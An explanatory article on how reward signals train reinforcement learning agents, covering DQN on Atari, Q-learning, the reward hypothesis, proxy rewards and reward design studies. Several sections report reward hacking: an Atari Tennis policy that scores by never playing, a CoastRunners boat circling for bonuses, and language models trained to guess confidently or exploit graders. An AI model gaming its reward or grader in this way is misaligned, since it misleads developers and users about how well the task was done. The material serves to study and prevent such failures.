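# Learning from a score alone: how reward signals shape what reinforcement learning agents learn, and how they mislead

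## How an agent learns from a score alone

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a single number called the reward, and acts again. Its learning algorithm adjusts its choices to make the total reward over time as large as possible. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, emphasizes that the agent has to discover good actions by trying them and that the reward for an action may arrive long after it.

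Video games suit this arrangement because most of them already keep a score that goes up when the player does well. An engineer who wants an agent to play Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, does not have to define good play. The change in the game's score from one moment to the next can serve as the reward. This takes little work and has worked very well. But the game's designers wrote the scoring rules for human players, without learning algorithms in mind, so an agent may find ways to raise the score without playing well.

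### Agents, rewards and returns

At each step the agent receives an observation, which in a video game is usually the picture on the screen, and picks an action, such as pushing the joystick left. The environment, meaning everything the agent cannot change at will, responds with a new observation and a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions from observations, and learning means changing that rule. An episode is one run of the task from start to end, such as one game.

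The designer has to decide what produces the reward. Sutton and Barto give some common choices: a walking robot earns reward in proportion to its forward motion, a chess program gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, and a robot in a maze loses 1 for every step it spends inside. They say the designer uses the reward to communicate "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved".

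An agent that maximised only the next reward would pass up anything that pays off later. The usual aim is therefore the return, the sum of all rewards from a given moment on, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, ten points received at the next step count as 10, and ten points received five steps later count as 5.9. With γ at 0.99, the later points count as 9.5. A factor below 1 also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

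The discount factor can change what the agent has reason to do. One of Sutton and Barto's exercises describes a maze robot that gets +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement at escaping. Its return is 1 whether it escapes after ten steps or ten thousand. Discounting would give quicker escapes a higher return, and so would a reward of −1 per step.

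### What DQN received, and what it had to do without

The best-known agent to learn from a game score is DQN (deep Q-network), which the AI company DeepMind built to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested it on seven games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013).

They ran it in the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard Atari test suite, which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. The suite wraps an emulator of the console. It passes in joystick actions (there are 18, counting every direction with and without the button) and returns screens of 160 by 210 pixels, at 60 frames per second of play. It also turns each game into a reinforcement learning problem, in which an episode runs from the game's reset to its end and the reward is typically the change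 in score from one frame to the next. The suite is appealing partly because people outside the research field made the games, since researchers who invent their own test problems may unintentionally invent ones that suit their methods.

*A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) points out that a programmer must prepare every game by hand, locating the score in the console's memory and identifying the conditions under which play is over.

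This software gave DQN only the screen images, the set of legal actions, the changes in score, and a signal when the game ended. DQN was not told the rules or the aim of the game. It had no labels showing which pixels were a ball and which were a wall, and it could not read the emulator's memory. Mnih and colleagues compare its position to that of a human player. The comparison is accurate for the inputs, but a person playing Breakout for the first time already knows that balls bounce.

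The engineers did make a few choices for the agent. They shrank the picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels and supplied the last four frames together so that motion was visible. The agent chose an action only on every fourth frame, except in Space Invaders, where it chose on every third because the lasers blink on a cycle that made them invisible at every fourth frame.

A score change carries less information than the feedback most machine learning systems get. In supervised learning, the most common kind, each training example comes with a label, which is the right answer. If DQN had learned from labels, a screen with the ball falling to the left would have been paired with the action "left". A reward measures only how well the chosen action turned out. If the agent moves right and misses the ball in Breakout, it loses no points, so the reward is 0, the same as on almost every harmless step, and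 nothing in it indicates that "left" would have been better. Sutton and Barto distinguish evaluative feedback, which depends entirely on the action taken, from instructive feedback, which is the same whatever the learner did. An agent that gets only evaluative feedback has to try other actions to find out how well they turn out.

### Action values and the Q-learning update

DQN estimates action values so that it can choose well when rewards come late. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in situation s and acting well from then on. It can be high even when the immediate reward is zero, for example while a shot is on its way to a target. An agent with correct action values wouldn't need to plan ahead, because it could take the action with the highest value at every step.

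Q-learning is a method for estimating these values from experience. Royal Holloway, the London college, traces it to Chris Watkins's doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, and Sutton and Barto date it to 1989. After each step the algorithm revises one estimate:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a) ]

The agent was in situation s, took action a, received reward r and arrived in situation s′. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the current estimate for the best action available in s′. Adding the reward gives r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), a new estimate of the return that combines the reward just received with a guess about the rest. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the step size α (alpha) sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. If s′ is the end of the episode, the guess is zero.

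Murphy (2025) works through an example small enough to check by hand in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*. Three squares form a column, with an exit above the top square and another below the bottom one. The agent starts in the top square and can move up or down. Leaving by the lower exit earns a reward of 1, and every other move, including leaving by the upper exit, earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9, the step size is 1 (so each update completely replaces the old estimate), and all estimates start at zero.

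In the first episode the agent wanders up and down until it leaves by the lower exit by chance. Every update before the last gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. The final move earns 1, so "down from the bottom square" gets the value 1. In the second episode the agent goes straight down. The move out of the top square still gets 0, because the middle square has no value yet, but the move out of the middle square gets 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third episode "down from the top square" becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The agent also steps back up once from the bottom square, and that move gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In the fourth episode the agent steps up from the middle square, and that move gets 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73.

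| After episode | Top, down | Middle, up | Middle, down | Bottom, up | Bottom, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |

The value of "up from the top square" stays at 0. "Down" now has the higher value in every square, so the agent has a correct policy, although nobody told it where the valuable exit was. Information about the reward spread backwards from the lower exit, one square per episode. Every estimate stayed at 0 until the agent first reached that exit by chance.

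A step size of 1 works here because nothing in the column is random. When outcomes vary, a single lucky result would overwrite everything the agent had learned about an action, so practitioners use smaller steps. With a step size of 0.5, the value of "down from the bottom square" would have risen to 0.5 after the first success and 0.75 after the second.

The agent must also keep trying actions that look inferior, or it may never discover that one of them is better. The usual method is to take a random action with a small probability ε (epsilon) and the best-looking action otherwise. Q-learning converges on the correct values if the agent stores them in a table, keeps trying every action in every situation, and uses suitable step sizes.

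### From a table to a network

No table could hold an entry for every possible Atari screen. DQN replaces the table with a neural network that takes the last four frames and outputs an estimated value for each legal action. Training changes the network's weights so that its estimate for the action taken moves towards r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), the same target as in the column of squares. Because all screens share the same weights, an adjustment for one screen also changes the estimates for similar screens. This lets the agent handle screens it has never seen, but the guarantee of convergence no longer holds.

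Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, and a network that learns from them in order tends to become unstable. Mnih and colleagues therefore stored the most recent million frames of experience and trained the network on random samples from them, a technique called experience replay. The agent began by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions fell to a tenth over the first million frames. Training lasted ten million frames per game. They used the same network design and learning parameters for all seven games, changing only the frame interval for Space Invaders.

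In a recording from Seaquest, a submarine game, the network predicted points before the agent scored them. The predicted value jumped when an enemy appeared at the edge of the screen, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and fell back once the enemy was gone.

The table gives average scores, except in the human column, which gives an expert player's median score after about two hours of playing each game. "Best earlier learner" is the better of two previous reinforcement learning methods, both of which relied on hand-designed visual features.

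| Game | Random play | Best earlier learner | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat both earlier learners on every game and the expert on three. An evolutionary method with a hand-built object detector had the best single game of Space Invaders, with 1,720 points against DQN's 1,075. Mnih and colleagues attribute the large deficits in the last three rows to those games needing strategies that extend over a long time. This fits the small example, where value moves backwards gradually.

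Whether DQN is "better than a human" depends a lot on which human. Bellemare and colleagues had earlier recorded a beginner who averaged 156 points at Seaquest, so DQN's 1,705 is about eleven times a beginner's score and a sixteenth of an expert's. For the larger 2015 version of DQN, Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports results on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%. On that scale, with the expert as the 100% mark, the 2013 version scores about 560% at Breakout and 6% at Seaquest.

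### Why score changes add up to the score

If the reward at each step is the change in score, the rewards of a whole episode have a simple sum. Write S₀ for the score at the start and S₁, S₂ and so on for the score after each step. In a game of four steps,

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ = (S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + (S₃ − S₂) + (S₄ − S₃) = S₄ − S₀

Each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. In a game of any length, the undiscounted rewards therefore add up to the final score minus the initial score. Most games start at zero, so the sum is the final score. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats an agent's score in an episode and its undiscounted sum of rewards as the same quantity.

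Score changes can serve as rewards because they add up to the final score. An agent that maximises their plain sum therefore maximises its final score, regardless of how or when it earns the points. But designers seldom train on the plain sum, and each of their usual changes breaks this equality. Suppose the score in one game runs 0, 0, 10, 10, 30, giving rewards of 0, 10, 0 and 20, while in a second game all 30 points arrive on the last step. Both games end with a score of 30, but discounting favours early points, so with γ at 0.9 the first has a return of 23.58 and the second 21.87. Reward clipping, which limits every reward to the range from −1 to 1, makes the totals 2 and 1. If the designers add a bonus of 5 for picking up a key, and the agent picks it up only in the second game, the undiscounted totals become 30 and 35.

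There are practical reasons for all three changes. Machado and colleagues report, for example, that agents generally reach higher undiscounted scores when they train on discounted rewards. This is an empirical regularity that the algebra does not guarantee. Once the identity fails, a policy that is best by the training reward may no longer be best by final score.

### The reward, the score and the task

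A result such as "168 at Breakout" therefore involves more than one quantity. DQN trained on a discounted sum of clipped rewards, but Mnih and colleagues reported the ordinary score in the unmodified game. Both differ from the intended task of playing the game well, which nobody wrote down as a number.

The training reward and the reported score can diverge measurably. Mnih and colleagues noted that clipping rewards could hurt performance, since the agent cannot distinguish a large prize from a small one. The evaluation uses real points, so any such harm would lower the reported score. Of their two measures of progress during training, the average reward per game fluctuated from one test to the next, while the network's predicted values rose smoothly. The smooth rise suggests that learning was stable, but the predicted values are the agent's estimates of discounted, clipped reward, and they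 can rise without a matching rise in score.

A gap between the score and the intended task is harder to detect, because it does not appear in the results table. When Bellemare and colleagues tested agents on Tennis, winning a point took fairly elaborate play, but losing one was easy. A simple baseline that took no action avoided every negative reward and scored higher than every other policy, including all the learning agents. Bellemare and colleagues also gave the suite an optional time limit, partly because an agent that never serves could make a game of Tennis last forever. The problem here comes from the score itself, not from discounting or clipping, because an agent that refuses to play scores higher than one that tries and loses. Machado and colleagues describe a related failure, in which an agent circles through a loop of small rewards and ignores what people would consider the main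 goal of the game. They still used score as their measure because it was the most common one.

### Graded answers in place of game scores

The same scheme now trains language models. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, lists human feedback and reasoning models among the areas the field has expanded into. The model writes an answer to a prompt, a grader marks it, and the learning algorithm makes highly marked answers more likely. The grader may be a program that checks a result, another model, or a person. In the terms used for Atari, the observation is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds the next word or piece of a word, and an episode is one complete answer. Murphy writes the reward as zero at every step until the answer ends, when the whole answer gets a single mark. The undiscounted sum of rewards is therefore the mark, just as in a game it is the final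 score. One mark for hundreds of words gives little information about which of them helped. A common algorithm called GRPO gets more information from the marks by comparing several answers to the same prompt, often about eight. It subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct and get 1 while the rest get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer counts as +1.73 and each wrong one as −0.58. Every word of an answer gets that answer's figure, including any faulty steps in an answer that came out right. Developers usually also subtract a penalty when the model drifts far from its original behaviour, because it can otherwise overfit to the grader. The model is then trained on the grader's mark adjusted by the penalty, and neither the original mark nor the adjusted one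 is the same thing as a good answer, which is what the developers wanted.

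## Deciding whether a score can stand for the task

Training on a score makes sense only if a higher score means that the agent is doing the task better. This condition can fail in two ways. Sometimes no reward of the usual kind can express the task. More often a suitable reward exists, but it is hard to measure or the agent would earn it too rarely, so the designer trains the agent on a substitute, called a proxy reward.

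### What one number can express

In 2004 Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook, proposed the reward hypothesis, the idea that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which it holds.

Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is the full sequence of observations and actions. Because most tasks involve chance, the preferences must also cover lotteries, such as a 90% chance of one history and a 10% chance of another. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest observation and action, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can reproduce the preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Four are John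 von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical conditions for rational choice, and the fifth is a new condition concerning time.

Completeness requires that, for every pair of lotteries, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who thinks that justice and mercy cannot be compared at all violates it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) gives the more everyday example of a walk on the beach and eating breakfast, which have no obvious common scale.

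Transitivity requires that preferences not run in a circle. A designer who prefers a fast game to a safe one, a safe game to a high-scoring one, and a high-scoring game to a fast one violates it. No numbers assigned to the three games can match these preferences, because the fast game's number would have to be larger than itself.

Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option must not change which of the two is better. Goals with a limit can break this condition. Suppose a delivery firm wants as many deliveries as possible while using at most 10 litres of fuel on average. Plan A makes 5 deliveries on 10 litres, and plan B makes 8 on 12 litres. The firm prefers A, since B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the van goes out. Plan A then averages 2.5 deliveries and 5 litres, and plan B averages 4 deliveries and 6 litres. Both are within the limit,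 so the firm now prefers B.

Continuity requires that, for any three outcomes ranked best, middle and worst, there is some probability at which a gamble between the best and the worst is as good as getting the middle one for certain. A passenger who would accept no chance of a fatal crash, however small, for a faster journey violates this condition.

Bowling and colleagues call the fifth condition temporal γ-indifference. Under this condition, adding the same first step before two possible futures may shrink the difference in their value by a factor γ, but may not reverse which is better. A designer who wants the total score to be exactly 1 every time breaks this condition. If chance first gives the agent 0 points or 1, and the agent then picks an action worth 0 or 1, the better action is the one worth 1 after a start of 0, and the one worth 0 after a start of 1.

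A preference that fails only the fifth condition can still be turned into rewards. The first four conditions guarantee that the value of each whole history can be expressed as a number, and the change in that number from step to step can serve as the reward. These changes add up to the value of the whole history because the intermediate values cancel, just as changes in a game's score add up to the final score. But computing such a reward may require remembering everything that has happened. A video game partly solves this problem for the designer, because the program stores whatever its scoring rules depend on, such as which bricks are already gone.

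### Tasks that depend on what came before

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, approached the question from the designer's side. They imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, writing a reward for Bob, an agent that maximises it. A Markov reward is one that depends only on the current situation, the action and the situation that follows. Alice may define her task in three ways:

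- as a set of acceptable policies, all of which must earn more than every policy outside the set
- as an ordering of policies from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked
- as an ordering of trajectories, meaning particular runs, so that she can say, for example, that reaching the goal safely within thirty steps is good and reaching a halfway point within twenty is acceptable

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that, for each kind of task it considers, there are some tasks that no Markov reward can express. In its clearest example, there are two situations and two actions, and Alice wants Bob to take a different action in each situation, but doesn't mind which action he takes in which.

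A little algebra shows why this fails. Suppose Bob alternates between a left room and a right room whatever he does, starting on the left. Let the reward in the left room be x₁ for action 1 and x₂ for action 2, and in the right room y₁ and y₂. Over the first two steps, the four possible policies earn:

| Action in left room | Action in right room | Discounted reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
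| 1 | 2 | x₁ + γy₂ | yes |
| 2 | 1 | x₂ + γy₁ | yes |
| 1 | 1 | x₁ + γy₁ | no |
| 2 | 2 | x₂ + γy₂ | no |

Later steps repeat the pattern and multiply every row by the same factor. The two acceptable rows add up to x₁ + x₂ + γy₁ + γy₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Because the sums are equal, no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones. For a similar reason, no choice of rewards can capture the task "always move in the same direction" in a grid where the agent's situation is just its position.

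The obstacle here is that the situation doesn't include Bob's previous action. If it did, Alice could solve the problem by giving him a reward of 1 whenever he does something different from last time. Bowling and colleagues identify the same obstacle, since this task violates their fifth condition.

Abel and colleagues also tested how often tasks have no suitable reward. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithm finds a reward when one exists and reports when none does, and its running time grows manageably with the size of the problem. But it needs a full model of the environment and an explicit description of the acceptable behaviour, which nobody has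 for an Atari game. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both.

### One number or several

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They imagine an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that an intelligent agent has to balance several objectives and should receive a separate reward for each.

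Their mathematical argument is partly right. Silver and colleagues had written that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, but a weighted sum cannot select every sensible compromise. For example, three ways of driving a taxi might score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 for speed and comfort. If speed has weight w and comfort has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no weights select the balanced drive, although many passengers would choose it.

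This rules out weighted sums, but not single numbers. A designer could set the reward at the end of each ride to the smaller of the two marks, which gives 0, 0 and 4. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger argument with strict priorities, such as putting safety first and using speed only to break ties. These violate continuity, so no single reward can represent them in general. A large penalty can produce the same ranking when the options are limited. If speed is worth at most 10 points per trip and any two policies with different crash risks differ by at least one crash in a thousand trips, a penalty above 10,000 points per crash always ranks the safer policy first.

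Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Animals pursue food, water, social contact and much else, and the value their brains assign to food depends on how hungry they are. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single reward can also be larger for eating when the agent is hungry.

Their practical argument is stronger. With separate rewards, engineers can see which objective was sacrificed when something goes wrong, and can change the balance without starting again. But someone still has to decide how to trade off the objectives before the agent can pick an action.

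The pebble story is a thought experiment about which abilities might emerge, and it doesn't help with choosing a reward. Vamplew and colleagues point out that it closely resembles a well-known AI safety warning, in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips uses up all available resources. If Silver and colleagues are right that a simple reward can produce very capable agents, choosing the wrong reward matters more.

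### When raising a proxy lowers the true reward

In practice designers usually train on a proxy and hope that improving it improves the real thing. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this hope precise. Let J₁ be the expected return of a policy under the true reward and J₂ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

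J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from policy π′ to policy π raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no pair of policies has this property, the rewards are unhackable, meaning that raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot only chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which together are truly worth 2.

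Ignoring differences in value can be just as risky. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values each at 1 is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, 2 to 1, although their true values are 2.5 and 3.

Safety is lost when the robot may act at random. The proxy that was safe before rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom. One policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, so its proxy and true returns are both 0.6. Another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, so its proxy return is lower, at 0.5, but its true return is higher, at 1.5.

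Two rewards are unhackable if switching policies never raises the return under one while lowering it under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random, with fixed probabilities in each situation), this holds only if the two rewards rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Their proof covers any environment with finitely many situations and actions.

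The idea is easiest to see for policies that can remember a coin toss. Suppose two rewards never disagree about which of two policies is better. Then they share a best policy and a worst policy. We can rescale each reward so that the worst policy has expected return 0 and the best has expected return 1. If an agent tosses a weighted coin once, at the start, and follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise, its expected return is λ under both rewards.

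Now suppose that another policy gets 0.3 under the first reward and 0.7 under the second. It is worse than the coin-tossing agent at λ = 0.5 under the first reward and better under the second, so the rewards disagree after all. To avoid any such disagreement, every policy must get the same figure under both rewards, which means that the rewards rank all policies identically.

The proof for policies without such a memory is longer. It uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as the weights.

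Skalse and colleagues show that the result holds even if we consider only policies close to the best under the proxy, or only policies that act almost without randomness. But for a finite list of policies, such as the robot's eight fixed cleaning plans, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that differs from it and still distinguishes some policies. The designer has to find an unhackable proxy, though, and nothing guarantees that a game's score is one.

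The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable whether its disagreement with the true reward amounts to a hundredth of a point or a disaster. It also counts as hackable if some policy scores very high on the true reward but low on the proxy, such as one where a dishwashing robot solves climate change, even though training would almost never find that policy. A hackable proxy may therefore still work well. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and others, who built proxies by hand for nine settings and found that training on them led to reward hacking in five.

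This worry is more familiar as Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. It is popularly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in language models. Early in training, answers with high marks tend to be better answers. Strong training then pushes the model towards unusual answers that the grader was never built to judge, where high marks no longer reliably indicate quality. The same pattern appears in games. In the boat race CoastRunners, an agent circled to collect bonus items instead of following the course.

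Skalse and colleagues prove that policies on which the two rewards disagree almost always exist. Goodhart's law, a generalisation from experience rather than a theorem, is that strong optimisation tends to find these policies.

### Checking an incentive by hand

Some bad incentives are easy to find before training. Suppose a language model gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If its answer has probability p of being right, answering scores p on average and saying "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

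Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models state falsehoods with confidence partly because tests give no points for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a model that guessed on 365 such questions would score about 1 point and state about 364 falsehoods, while one that admitted ignorance every time would score 0.

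The same problem arises with GRPO, the algorithm that compares several answers to one prompt. Suppose that of eight answers, one is a lucky guess, six are wrong and one is "I don't know". The lucky guess counts as +2.65, and each of the others counts as −0.38. Training therefore discourages the honest answer just as much as the wrong ones.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for errors. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), the average for answering is

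p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so the designer can choose how sure the model must be for answering to score better on average than "I don't know", which scores 0. The table gives the average mark for answering.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
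| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3. They want test designers to state the threshold in the instructions so that models can adapt to it. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who use such tests to choose between models favour the ones that guess.

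A penalty works as intended only if the model can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. A model that is 95% confident but right 60% of the time will keep answering at t = 0.9 and lose 3 points on average. Some researchers therefore reward accurate confidence as well. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model states a confidence between 0 and 1 along with its answer. It gets 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and its stated confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.36 if it states a confidence of 0.6, but only 0.2 if it states 1. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a way to adjust rewards of this general kind so that abstaining gets a higher reward than answering when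 confidence is below a chosen level.

Experiments give some support for rewarding models when they abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controlled the balance between reducing wrong answers and preserving accuracy.

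### Errors in published driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied similar arithmetic to research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and studied 10 of them closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details. For nine of the ten, they could compare a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

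It is easy to design a reward that mistakenly scores a crash above staying parked. Suppose a reward gives 100 points for a 10-kilometre trip, in proportion to the distance covered, and deducts 20 for a crash. A parked car gets 0, while a car that crashes halfway gets 50 − 20 = 30.

Raising the penalty to 150 puts the two in the right order, since the crash now gets −100. But a car that completes half its trips and crashes halfway through the others averages 0, the same as a parked car. The reward therefore favours driving over parking as long as the car crashes less than once every 15 kilometres. A designer who wanted driving to score higher than parking only if the car completed at least 100,000 trips per crash would need a penalty of about ten million points. The continuity condition requires that there be a crash probability at which driving and parking are equally good, and calculating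 it shows how much risk an agent maximising the reward would accept.

None of the nine rewards passed this second test. Knox and colleagues compared them with a rough estimate of how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers would score higher on average by driving than by staying parked. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

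A small crash penalty is defensible early in training, when the agent crashes constantly and a heavy penalty may teach it never to move, much as doing nothing was the best policy in Atari Tennis. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true size as the driving improves.

The two calculations belong to a set of eight checks. Two others look for definite faults, namely rewards for particular means, such as staying in the middle of the lane, and loopholes that trained agents exploit. At least 13 of the 19 papers used such rewards for means. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The remaining four checks are warnings about outcomes that the reward leaves out, outcomes that it counts twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete published descriptions.

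These checks require human judgement. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating a reward, but it describes some of the checks as impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

### How experts design rewards, and how often they err

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, watched it and changed the reward.

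Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour to train an agent for a small task called Hungry Thirsty. Most were doctoral students, and the rest included a postdoctoral researcher, master's students and advanced undergraduates. The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

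Participants wrote a reward by choosing four numbers. The last column below corresponds to the true task, and the other two are rewards that participants wrote.

| The agent is | Participant 25 | Participant 23 | True task |
|---|---|---|---|
| hungry and thirsty | −1 | −0.05 | 0 |
| hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 | 0.5 | 1 |
| neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Participant 25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being only hungry was better than being only thirsty. This ranking seems sensible for single moments, but an agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time. Under this reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at nearly every step.

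Participant 23's reward worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite corners. At the greatest distance, nine steps in this grid, the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching the food before it is thirsty again. Staying at the water for 0.5 a step then has a higher expected return. Abel and colleagues had proved that some tasks have no single reward that works across several environments. Such a reward did exist for this task, in the last column, but many participants did not find it.

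Of the 30 final rewards, 83% led to the right behaviour in the easy layouts, but 53% failed in at least one layout. Participants' comments while working suggest a reason, since 83% of participants considered how good each state was but only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Nearly all participants (97%) added rewards for intermediate progress, although every available algorithm could learn from the true reward alone.

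Trial and error also led people to tune their rewards to the algorithm and settings they happened to be using. Booth and colleagues retested every reward with three standard algorithms. Among 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of the algorithms. For one of them, a later version of DQN accumulated about 138,000 points of true performance over training with the discarded reward and about 1,000 with the submitted one.

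Booth and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger experiment without participants. They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the true task. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Success in one experiment may therefore be weak evidence that a reward suits the task.

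Hungry Thirsty is a toy problem, and an hour is a short time. But real tasks have far more than four numbers to set, and their designers seldom have a true measure to check the result against.

### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

People find it easier to say which of two runs is better than to give each one a score. Muslimani and colleagues use this in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), where their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares how a reward ranks sample behaviour with how a person ranks it. For example, four runs make six pairs, and if the reward and the person agree on five pairs and disagree on one, a standard rank correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The designer can calculate this without training an agent.

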